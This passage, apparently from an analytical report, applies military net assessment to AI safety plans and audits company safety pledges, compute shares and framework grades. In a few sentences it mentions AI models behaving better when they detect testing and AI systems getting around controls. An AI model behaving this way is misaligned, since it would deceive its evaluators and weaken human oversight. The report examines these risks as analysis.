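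Interceptors, unlike army divisions that survive a war, can't be used again in the next one, so the United States could fail to meet two of these commitments even if the wars came a year or two apart. The first 38 days of major combat probably account for most of the Patriots fired. If about 1,000 were fired in those days, another campaign of the same intensity would use up the remaining stock.

The calculation lacks an estimate of what a war with China would require. CBO warned that the shortfall would be especially serious against an enemy with many ballistic and cruise missiles, which describes China, but it did not publish a number for this. The evidence shows that the available means have shrunk by more than half and will stay low for years, which makes a gap in the Pacific very likely, but it does not show how big the gap is.

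In September the Pentagon's inspector general, citing the department's own acquisition office, reported "strategic inventory shortfalls". President Trump said that month that the country had "more munitions than we could ever possibly even think of using", and Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of the war, said his forces were "ready for any contingency". The president's remark might be true of munitions as a whole, since the United States has plenty of short-range guided bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs described in March how American aircraft could switch to such weapons once they had weakened Iran's defences. But these bombs cannot intercept missiles, and Park finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD for that.

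### The Pentagon's account of itself

At the end of September 2026, the Pentagon sent Congress a report on its progress in carrying out the National Defense Strategy. *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats* (Tucker, 2026) found that the report listed accomplishments but obscured depleted arsenals, distractions from the strategy and a quiet retreat from the defence of Europe.

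This is one reporter's reading. The Pentagon has a fair reason not to tell China how many missiles it has left, but CBO and the inspector general had described the shortage publicly two weeks earlier, so a report could have acknowledged it without revealing anything new. The omission about Europe matters because a country can close the gap between its commitments and its forces by promising less as well as by building more, and Congress needs to know which is happening.

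The Pentagon has also weakened one of its own sources of evidence, the office that oversees weapons testing. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025) reports Hegseth's claim that his May 2025 cuts would save $300 million a year. Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the eventual reduction at 74% of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget. Hegseth originally ordered a cut of only about half, so the two counts probably cover different groups.

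By August 2026 the office had also taken all its public reports off its website, including some that had been there for years, although the law requires it to publish its annual reports online. An official said adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics suspected the Pentagon wanted less scrutiny while asking for a record $1.5 trillion budget.

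The official's concern is reasonable, since AI makes it much easier to piece together scattered facts. But the 2018 commission had argued for releasing more information about the military's main problems, because rivals already knew about them and secrecy mostly kept Congress and the public from judging whether the Pentagon was solving them.

Test results also affect estimates of a gap's size. If one interceptor reliably destroys one missile, 1,000 Patriot interceptors can stop 1,000 missiles. If crews have to fire two at each target to be confident of a hit, they can stop only 500. Without the test reports, outsiders can estimate how many interceptors there are but have less evidence about how well they work.

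### Spend more or promise less

Critics of the commissions object that such panels nearly always recommend more spending, when the country could cut its commitments instead. *Sustainable Defense: More Security, Less Spending* (2019) opposed both the Pentagon's 2018 strategy and the commission's review of it, and argued for starting with the country's vital interests and role in the world, then providing the resources those require.

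The record gives the critics some support. In 2010 a review panel warned of a coming "train wreck", in 2014 another called the armed forces "inadequate" for the future, and the commissions of 2018 and 2024 each found that things had got worse. One would expect these findings if the gap was real and nobody closed it, but also if Congress kept appointing people, some of them twice, who believed in a large global role for the United States.

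The commissions also considered lowering the country's strategic aims. In 2018 the members wrote that this might be necessary if Congress did not provide the money. The 2024 commission argued that earlier attempts to reduce the American presence in Europe and the Middle East had emboldened adversaries, and that the United States then had to send forces back. It also noted that China has interests worldwide, so even a strategy aimed only at China would need a global presence.

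This is a good argument against sudden withdrawals, but it doesn't show that every existing commitment is worth its cost. To show that, the commissions would have had to estimate the forces and money needed for several strategies, including a more modest one, as the Pentagon did for President Carter in 1977. They did not, so their reports make a much better case that American commitments and forces don't match than that more spending is the right remedy.

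More money will not help much with interceptors before the early 2030s. The administration asked for $21 billion for munitions in June 2026, but even if Congress approves all of it, factories will need years to deliver. Until then, the government can reduce the gap mainly by deciding which allies the remaining interceptors will protect and which wars to stay out of.

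## Carrying the method over to AI

An analyst can count interceptors and estimate how many missiles they have to stop. AI safety plans are harder to assess because it is often unclear how many resources they require or what risks they must address. Most analysts who have applied net assessment to AI have studied the easier question of which country is ahead.

### Comparing countries

The Pentagon's research and engineering office asked RAND for a way to assess military competition in a single technology. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) describes a three-step method. Specialists first establish the state of the art and how countries compare, using patents, scientific papers and a review of each country's research and industry. Officers, strategists, engineers and regional experts then spend a day discussing how the technology could be used in particular scenarios.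 They score each use for the military advantage it would give and the time it would take to develop and field. Finally, intelligence officials correct the results using what they know about rivals' plans and countermeasures.

RAND and its partners did this 17 times in 18 months, including once for AI and once for autonomous systems. They worked much faster than the Office of Net Assessment, which could take several years over a single classified paper.

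The RAND team followed Marshall in treating military power as dependent on the scenario, and warned against comparing like with like. A country defends against missiles with missile defences and against cyberattacks with good security, not with more missiles and malware. Counting each country's best AI models likewise does little to show whether either country could withstand what the other might do with its models.

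However, the team reversed the usual order of a net assessment. They started with a technology that both the United States and a rival already considered important, rather than starting with a strategic problem and asking which tools matter. This made the work manageable, but it is a poor way to find neglected problems. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can't compare technologies from different areas. If an AI system and a new laser could do the same job, separate assessments would not show which did it better. For a safety plan, the main limitation is that the workshop scores cover military advantage and speed of development, not whether anyone could keep the system under control.

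*Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) used a Chinese dataset, probably made public by accident, to estimate what a rival's targeting software could do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found the dataset in August 2023 on a public website for sharing AI training images. It was called *Zhousidun*, after the Chinese name for the US Navy's Aegis combat system, and contained 608 pictures of American and allied warships with boxes drawn around their radars and missile launchers.

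They trained a widely used, freely available detection model on the pictures, assuming that China's military was unlikely to have a better one. On the dataset's own test pictures, the model scored 0.926 out of 1 on a measure that rewards finding all the right objects and nothing else. They then made computer-generated images of a destroyer on the open sea and tested the model on them.

| Images of the computer-generated ship | Overall score | Components found | Detections that were correct |
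|---|---|---|---|
| All angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| From the side and above | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| From nearly overhead, like a satellite | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

If the images from all angles contained 100 radars and launchers, the model would find 26 of them and raise about 4 false alarms. Gupta and colleagues thought no military was likely to field such a model, although adding a small number of real images could make it much better. They could not tell whether the dataset came from a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate hoping to impress employers. The experiment therefore shows what anybody could do with these pictures and free software, but it does not establish what the Chinese navy can do.

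The fall from 0.926 to 0.45 also shows that a system can score twice as high on test material that resembles its training data as on other material. Analysts assessing safety measures should therefore be wary of a safeguard that has passed only its developer's own tests.

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) proposes measuring a nation's AI power by its computing capacity and the number of advanced models it can field. It emphasises bottlenecks, since a country with plenty of chips can't use them without enough electricity and cooling water. The model is qualitative so far. Like the other two projects, it measures national rivalry. A country could lead on all these measures without a workable plan to keep its own AI systems safe.

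### Borrowing Marshall's habits

Some writers on catastrophic risk have suggested using net assessment for AI more broadly. They make three main proposals.

The first way to apply net assessment to AI is to study the incentives inside AI organisations. During the early Cold War, RAND analysts expected the Soviet Union to move its bombers to bases deep in the interior, where they would be safer. They had not accounted for a bureaucracy that already had runways near the border. An AI company may have similar habits. Suppose it promises its safety team a tenth of its chips, and the product team wants the same chips for a launch. An analyst who treats the company as a single decision-maker will expect it to keep the promise. Marshall would have asked who allocates the chips and what that person's bonus depends on.

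The second proposal is to collect standardised data over many years on subjects such as chip production, spending, the supply of skilled people and progress in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The CIA's long series on Soviet spending is a good precedent.

The third is to look for ways to limit or avoid a competition as well as win it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on arms control while remaining rivals. Cost imposition, by contrast, can make a rival fear an attack. In AI, pushing a competitor to spend more could make everyone less safe, unless the extra money goes to safety.

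So far these are only proposals, and their supporters concede that studying a rival's bureaucracy is less useful when the rival is flexible and hard to predict. AI companies are much younger than the Soviet defence ministry was and reorganise more often, so what an analyst learns about one may soon be out of date.

### Attempts to audit AI plans

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to an audit of commitments against capabilities. It compares AI policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical tools officials would need to carry them out. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to notify the European Commission if they train a model with more than 10^25 calculations. The researchers found no way to verify whether someone was training a large model, so the Commission would have to rely largely on developers to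 report themselves. The act also requires developers of the riskiest general models to evaluate them, but for many risks no evaluations existed.

Reuel and colleagues also found that governments were short of technical staff. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software escaped close scrutiny partly because engineers at the American aviation regulator didn't fully understand its risks. *Position* is a gap analysis because it compares what the rules require with the tools and people available. But it doesn't estimate how large any gap is, and it describes the tools as they stood in 2024. It also says little about how developers might adapt to enforcement, which a net assessor would want to know.

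A companion survey, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), sorts the missing tools by what they would let regulators do, such as gain access to a model, verify a claim or prevent theft. An assessor could use it as a checklist.

*AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines what five American proposals assume about which risks matter, who should oversee them, who would do the work, and whether the proposed mechanisms would achieve their aims. Most of the proposals rely on skilled people. This raises the problem of simultaneity, because a government that adopted several at once might need the same few specialists for all of them.

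*We need breadth first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for a plan Google published in April 2025 to work. If the conditions were independent and each 90% likely, the plan would have a 43% chance of success (0.9 to the eighth power). The conditions are probably related, so the true figure could be higher, but the calculation shows why a plan can be weak even when each part looks sound. Alternative routes to the same goal help because only one has to work.

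Other authors start from the available means. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans by the political will they need and the time they allow for safety work. That time might be ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if only the US government acts, and two to nine months if a leading company acts alone. In the worst of the four cases, a small team inside a company has only limited computing power. *Ten people on the inside* considers a similar situation and argues that ten thoughtful employees with a minimal budget could still reduce the risk substantially. That may be true, but the argument doesn't show how much risk would remain.

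The most detailed plan is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. One reader commented that it seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it omits a government takeover of the AI companies. The comment raises a good question about authority, a resource that plans often take for granted. In *Additional research for Plan A*, published a day after the scenario, the group itself called for more research on whether the plan is feasible.

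None of these authors estimates both what a plan needs and what it has. Several features of AI make that difficult, and some people may conclude that net assessment is the wrong model altogether.

### Who is the opponent?

Marshall compared the United States with the Soviet Union, but an AI safety plan may have no single rival. The plan could fail because AI capabilities grow too quickly, because commercial competition leads companies to skimp on safety, or because AI systems get around the controls.

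The pace of growth works more like a deadline than an opponent in Marshall's sense, who would study the plan and respond to it. Suppose a team needs eight weeks to test each model and its company releases one every twelve weeks, which leaves four weeks to spare. If the company starts releasing a model every six weeks, the team is two weeks short each time, even though it works as well as before. An analyst can calculate that gap from the workload and the release schedule.

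Commercial competition is much closer to what Marshall studied. Companies watch one another, and if one releases a model early, another may shorten its tests to keep up. The second company's ability to keep its safety promise then depends partly on the first. The companies' finances, habits and expectations all affect how they react to one another, and war games could help explore those reactions.

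An AI model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it does in ordinary use, much as an army might hide weapons from inspectors. But the Soviet military kept many of its habits for decades, while AI companies replace their models within months, so what an assessor learns about one model may not apply to the next.

The best reply to the objection is to identify the opposition separately for each commitment. Marshall's office did something similar when it assessed Central Europe and the naval balance in different papers. This works reasonably well, but an assessor who keeps the three kinds of opposition entirely apart will underestimate the danger, because they reinforce one another. Competition can speed up capability growth and leave less time to study how models behave.

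### How far ahead to look

The Office of Net Assessment often looked 20 or 30 years ahead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a 20-year assessment would mostly cover the period after the most important decisions have been made.

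Their main evidence is a study by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. It estimated that the combined test score of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or by about 29 points a year instead of 15. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

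METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. At 1.9 times the old pace, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, which is the figure Lifland and colleagues used. If the true speed-up is only 1.1 times, AI's contribution to it is very small.

The same group's earlier forecasts were more cautious. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*. They later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for other influences on the pace. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for automated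 coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave even odds that AI would match the best human researchers before 2029. His model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. The sharp revision came less than three months later. Even then, the group's methods gave dates ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028.

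These forecasts come from one small group and concern different milestones, so they are not a survey of expert opinion. But they show that a careful forecaster's dates can move more than a year in either direction within a few months. An assessor would be unwise to base a whole assessment on a single forecast.

Schmid and colleagues reply to the objection about long horizons by noting that a net assessment typically covers the duration of the competition, which was decades for the Cold War but need not be for AI. The assessor can also test a plan against several dates. Suppose a company needs a year to build a safeguard and starts in December 2026. The safeguard will be about five months late if the dangerous capability arrives in July 2027, but about six months early if the capability arrives in mid-2028.

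Training specialists and setting up a regulator take years, so an assessor who looks only twelve months ahead will tend to dismiss both as too slow. If AI then develops more slowly than expected, the government will lack the people it needs. The right horizon also depends partly on policy, because a successful agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 would make long-term assessment useful again. It therefore makes sense to assess a plan over at least two periods, one short and one long.

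### Who has the information?

Marshall had trouble getting accurate information about American forces, but he worked inside the Pentagon for a secretary who could order the services to cooperate. Much of the evidence about AI belongs to private companies. METR's study shows that outsiders can get access if a company agrees, but that they may be able to share little of the evidence. METR judged that faster growth in training computing could not explain the acceleration at Anthropic, but the public version leaves out the evidence for this (凤凰网), so other researchers cannot check the conclusion.

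An assessor without access has to study both sides from outside, as the CIA studied the Soviet Union. This can still be useful. Berkeley's researchers learned something from 608 pictures on a public website, and companies publish far more than Soviet ministries did. But public documents may be too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this problem in language that leaves companies a lot of discretion.

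*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines how companies could organise such checks themselves. Internal auditors would probably see more than outsiders, but they would work for the company they were criticising. A chief executive could abolish their department, as McNamara and Hegseth did with their assessors. Outsiders with a legal right to see the data would be harder to remove, though they would need to protect trade secrets and details that could help other developers build dangerous systems.

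### What would be enough?

Subtracting available means from required means is useless if nobody can estimate what is required. A post on Anthropic's alignment research blog argued that researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to predict reliably whether a given attempt to align a model (get it to pursue the aims its developers intend) will succeed. If so, nobody can say how many researchers or how much computing power it would take to make an advanced system safe.

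Defence analysts faced a milder version of this problem with the force ratio NATO could withstand, because they could calculate the gap for each ratio. Alignment has no agreed unit of measurement. Doubling the number of researchers might solve alignment, or it might make no difference if they are all pursuing a mistaken idea.

One response is to keep revising the estimate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a US government project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. It recommends continuously checking whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans, and keeping the option to change course if it isn't. That is sensible, but the people checking would still need a standard for what counts as "on track".

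A better response is to start with commitments whose requirements are known. A promise to test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons is much more specific than a promise to make AI safe, which is about as vague as a promise to defend an ally. An analyst can ask how many specialists the tests require, how long they last, how much computing power they use and who can stop the release if the model fails. If the company has only half the specialists it needs, the plan has a gap, whatever the answer to the deeper scientific question.

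The audit can therefore show that a plan will fall short because it lacks something essential, but not that a plan is sufficient. A company might run every test on schedule and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing.

### What to keep and what to change

Some of Marshall's method needs little adjustment for AI. His separation of diagnosis from remedy would be particularly useful, because people who forecast AI often campaign about it too. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in the same post as their forecast. Readers who oppose a pause are likely to distrust the forecast even if it is right, and a separate diagnosis might persuade more of them.

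The problem of having to meet two commitments at once also applies to AI, and may matter more there than in war. Two distant wars can start years apart, but a single new model could become dangerously good at hacking and biology at the same time. A company would then have to act on both promises together, with a safety team that might be large enough for only one. Marshall's interest in bureaucratic habits is equally relevant, although an assessor will have to update the findings more often.

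The rest of the method needs redesigning. An assessor should identify what could defeat each commitment instead of assuming a single rival, and test the commitment against several possible dates. Access to company data would have to come from an agreement or a law. The assessor should also replace the total requirement, which nobody knows, with a list of things the plan cannot work without. The result would be a judgement on whether a particular organisation has the minimum it needs to carry out a particular promise in time, which is narrower than a net assessment of AI safety as a whole.

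## Reviews of AI safety promises against company conduct

Several groups compare AI developers' promises with their conduct. Developers publish little about the staff, money and computing power behind their promises, so these reviewers mostly score documents. A promise OpenAI made in 2023 about computing power and one that Anthropic now has to keep deserve a closer look.

### The White House commitments of 2023

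In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

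The researchers broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count.

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 |
| Anthropic | 24 |
| Google | 23 |
| Microsoft | 22 |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each |
| IBM | 16 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each |
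| Cohere | 13 |
| Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each |
| Adobe | 11 as printed, probably 15 |
| Apple | 4 |

The average score was 53%. The study's averages are correct only if Adobe scored 15 points. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Of the other five, three met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 points out of 48. The study gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% matches that total.

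Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator separately and agreed in 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%. All four then settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing, each awarding points 53% of the time, would agree in about 50% of cases (0.53² + 0.47²). Agreement beyond chance is then (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or about 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

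Vague commitments caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without defining what that involved. The researchers credited any constructive step, whatever else the company was doing, so Meta got the point for its partnerships with child-protection groups even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

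### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another set of companies promised to publish safety frameworks. These policies state which dangers a developer will test for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. SaferAI, a non-profit research group, rates the frameworks on how well they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

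The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses SaferAI's indicators for one of its six subject areas but has its own panel do the grading. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI. The newest edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators, with evidence up to 3 June. The panel's seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

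| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Company's own account of its framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | fully implemented |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | substantially implemented |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | none published |
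| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | no answer |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | no answer |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | no answer |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | no answer |

(The index also gives OpenAI's overall grade as C+ in one place, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 needed.)

Google DeepMind claimed to have carried out its whole framework, yet two companies that claimed less got better grades. This is consistent because the experts graded the quality of the frameworks, and a company can fully carry out a weak one. Anthropic and Meta chose an answer that came with a request to name the parts still missing, but neither named any.

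The experts complained that few thresholds were numerical, that OpenAI's leaders could overrule its safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind had the authority to stop a release. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

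The experts' grades are harder to check than the White House scores. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how often the experts agreed. Two of the 37 indicators also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its views. One is whether the company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. A company could oppose the ban and still test its models carefully. These two indicators probably had little effect on the ranking, though, because there were 35 others.

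### Good scores without means, and means without good scores

OpenAI ranked first in the White House study but failed the indicator most closely related to resources, which measured whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and Inflection passed, by describing safety checks before launch and their teams' powers to block malicious users. But Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive and most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the study's cut-off date, and the documents that earned Inflection its point could not show how many people were left to do this work.

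Z.ai, a Chinese developer, has published no framework and got a D−, but if its survey answers are true, it may be better prepared for an emergency than its grade suggests. It reported that it had tested withdrawing a model worldwide within 12 hours, run a live emergency drill in the past year and set up a round-the-clock duty roster. It was also the only company to say how many technical safety staff it had ("10+"). The institute could not verify these answers.

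Four of the White House indicators concern watermarks and other ways to identify AI-made sound and images. Companies that made no models for generating sound or images could meet all four automatically, which gave them as many points as Apple earned in total.

Suppose two companies promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the tests require 12 specialists. The first company publishes its policy and results in detail but has only 5 specialists. The second has 15 but publishes nothing. A reviewer who scores documents will give the first company full marks and the second none, even though only the second has enough specialists to run the tests.

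### Two rating instruments from 2026

Two recent instruments for assessing AI governance more generally have similar trouble with resources. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rates six existing arrangements, from the use of sentencing algorithms in American courts to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. Rost asks the same six questions about each and rates the answers as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The questions include whether outsiders have enough authority to correct or halt the AI system and whether the people affected can challenge decisions.

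Rost can therefore identify a lack of authority, and a safety plan needs authority as much as it needs staff. But none of the six questions requires a count of people, money or time. Rost rates American regulation of medical AI devices "strong" for accountability, partly because the regulator can order recalls and withdraw a device's authorisation. The regulator had authorised more than 1,250 such devices by early 2025, and the rating doesn't show whether it has enough staff to monitor them. The scale also only ranks the answers, so "adequate" is better than "strained" by an unknown amount. Rost made all 36 ratings alone and calls for independent raters to repeat the work.

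In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) rate proposals rather than existing arrangements. They measure how strongly a policy text emphasises each of five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. They developed the scoring rules with subject experts and computer analysis of policy texts. They deliberately do not judge whether a policy would work or is desirable.

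A bill that creates a testing agency with 200 staff and a budget could get nearly the same safety score as one that creates the agency but provides no money, if the two otherwise use much the same language. Carvão and colleagues can help a legislator pick out the bills that make safety promises from among hundreds. Someone would then have to work out what each promise requires and whether the bill provides it.

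### What companies object to

Companies have some fair objections to these scores. Only one of the eight White House commitments, the one on public reporting, required them to publish anything, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and still scored badly. Publishing too much about how it protects its model weights could also help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept both points, but note that at least one company met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. They also agree that some commitments did not suit every signatory, since several companies were scored on protecting model weights even though they mostly do not develop models.

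After the July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, Google DeepMind objected that such reviews captured only part of its safety work. It may well be right, and the institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. Companies could partly fix this by disclosing more, but xAI, which had answered earlier surveys, did not answer the one in 2026.

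Companies also object to the standard itself. An Anthropic executive argued that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a reason to make a different promise, but it does not affect whether a company has kept the one it made.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

The best-known dispute over resources concerns OpenAI's promise to give safety research a specific share of its computing power. On 5 July 2023 the company announced a team for "superalignment", the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, would lead the team, and they aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

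OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, but published neither the total nor a schedule. If the company had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20, or 5 a year if divided evenly. If OpenAI's total use then grew to 400 units a year, the team's 5 would be little more than 1% of it. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing.

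Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. A few days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more chips.

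This is good evidence that the team lacked what it needed, since Leike had run the team and was willing to be named. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI had already broken its promise. If the company was spreading 20 units evenly over four years, it owed the team only about 4 after ten months. The refused requests are stronger evidence, because a company that intended to deliver the rest later could have explained this to the team.

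Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That July, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. On 1 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and described this as what the company had said the year before.

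OpenAI's first promise was for research on controlling superintelligence, but the second could include filters and abuse monitoring that its products needed anyway. Altman gave no figures that would let outsiders check either promise. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's current promise has no such number. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company announced that it had met its safety framework's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows how quickly the company's wording changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. It based the 10 November announcement on its overall rate of progress and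 what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers acceleration in AI progress that the company either observes or expects. AI capabilities must improve at twice the pace they would without much help from AI, and automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, a year at the doubled pace would bring an 81-fold increase.

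Once the company has met the threshold, it plans to:

- fund and complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers
- keep central records of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their inner workings
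- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outside expert

These tasks are reasonably specific, but the policy gives no budget, staff numbers or deadlines for them. It makes one official responsible for ensuring they get enough resources and leaves more detailed goals to a separate roadmap. Anthropic describes those goals as public targets and "not hard commitments".

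Anthropic promised in its first policy, from 2023, to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. It now commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead of all competitors, or if competitors at the same level have strong protections that it has yet to match. It argues that if careful companies stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but Anthropic has still reduced the risk of a gap between its commitments and capabilities partly by promising less. The remaining delay rules may not even apply yet, since they concern highly capable models and Anthropic did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

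*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, still had $131 billion, and had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. These input measures suggest that the company can afford the work on its list, but they don't show whether it has assigned people or chips to that work. In its answers to the *AI Safety Index* survey, Anthropic named several safety research teams but gave no staff numbers.

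The evidence for the threshold is also thin. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Its redactions also kept METR, the outside evaluator, from publishing material that included forecasts for future models. The company said only that it was "evaluating the implications". *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, in the 2 November version of the filing, Anthropic had also admitted it had no plan for safely letting its AI, Claude, design and build its successors without substantial human oversight. The company was considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

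Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. The last one came out in August, so the next is due by February 2027. It should describe the company's progress on each of the measures on its list.

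## Counts of AI safety resources and inspections from outside

In September 2026, Anthropic published a kind of figure that these reviews usually lacked. It estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three things the public should be able to track: how computing is allocated, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well the company oversees its AI agents.

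The 6% figure is a more direct measure of a company's means than a grade for its policies. But it is Anthropic's own estimate, covers only eight days, and excludes the chips that serve customers.

### What counts as safety work

The percentage also depends heavily on definitions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for companies to show how they divide their computing. It counts work as capability research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The aim is to check whether a company has really slowed down, and a company under pressure to do so would be tempted to relabel capability research as safety. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are borderline.

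They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary company. It spends 64% of its computing on capability research, 4% on other research, 4% on classifiers that watch for misuse and 21% on serving customers, and 7% is idle. If "other research" is all safety research, the company could report any of these figures:

| What counts as safety work | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | all computing | 4% |
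| Safety research | research computing | 6% |
| Safety research and misuse classifiers | all computing | 8% |
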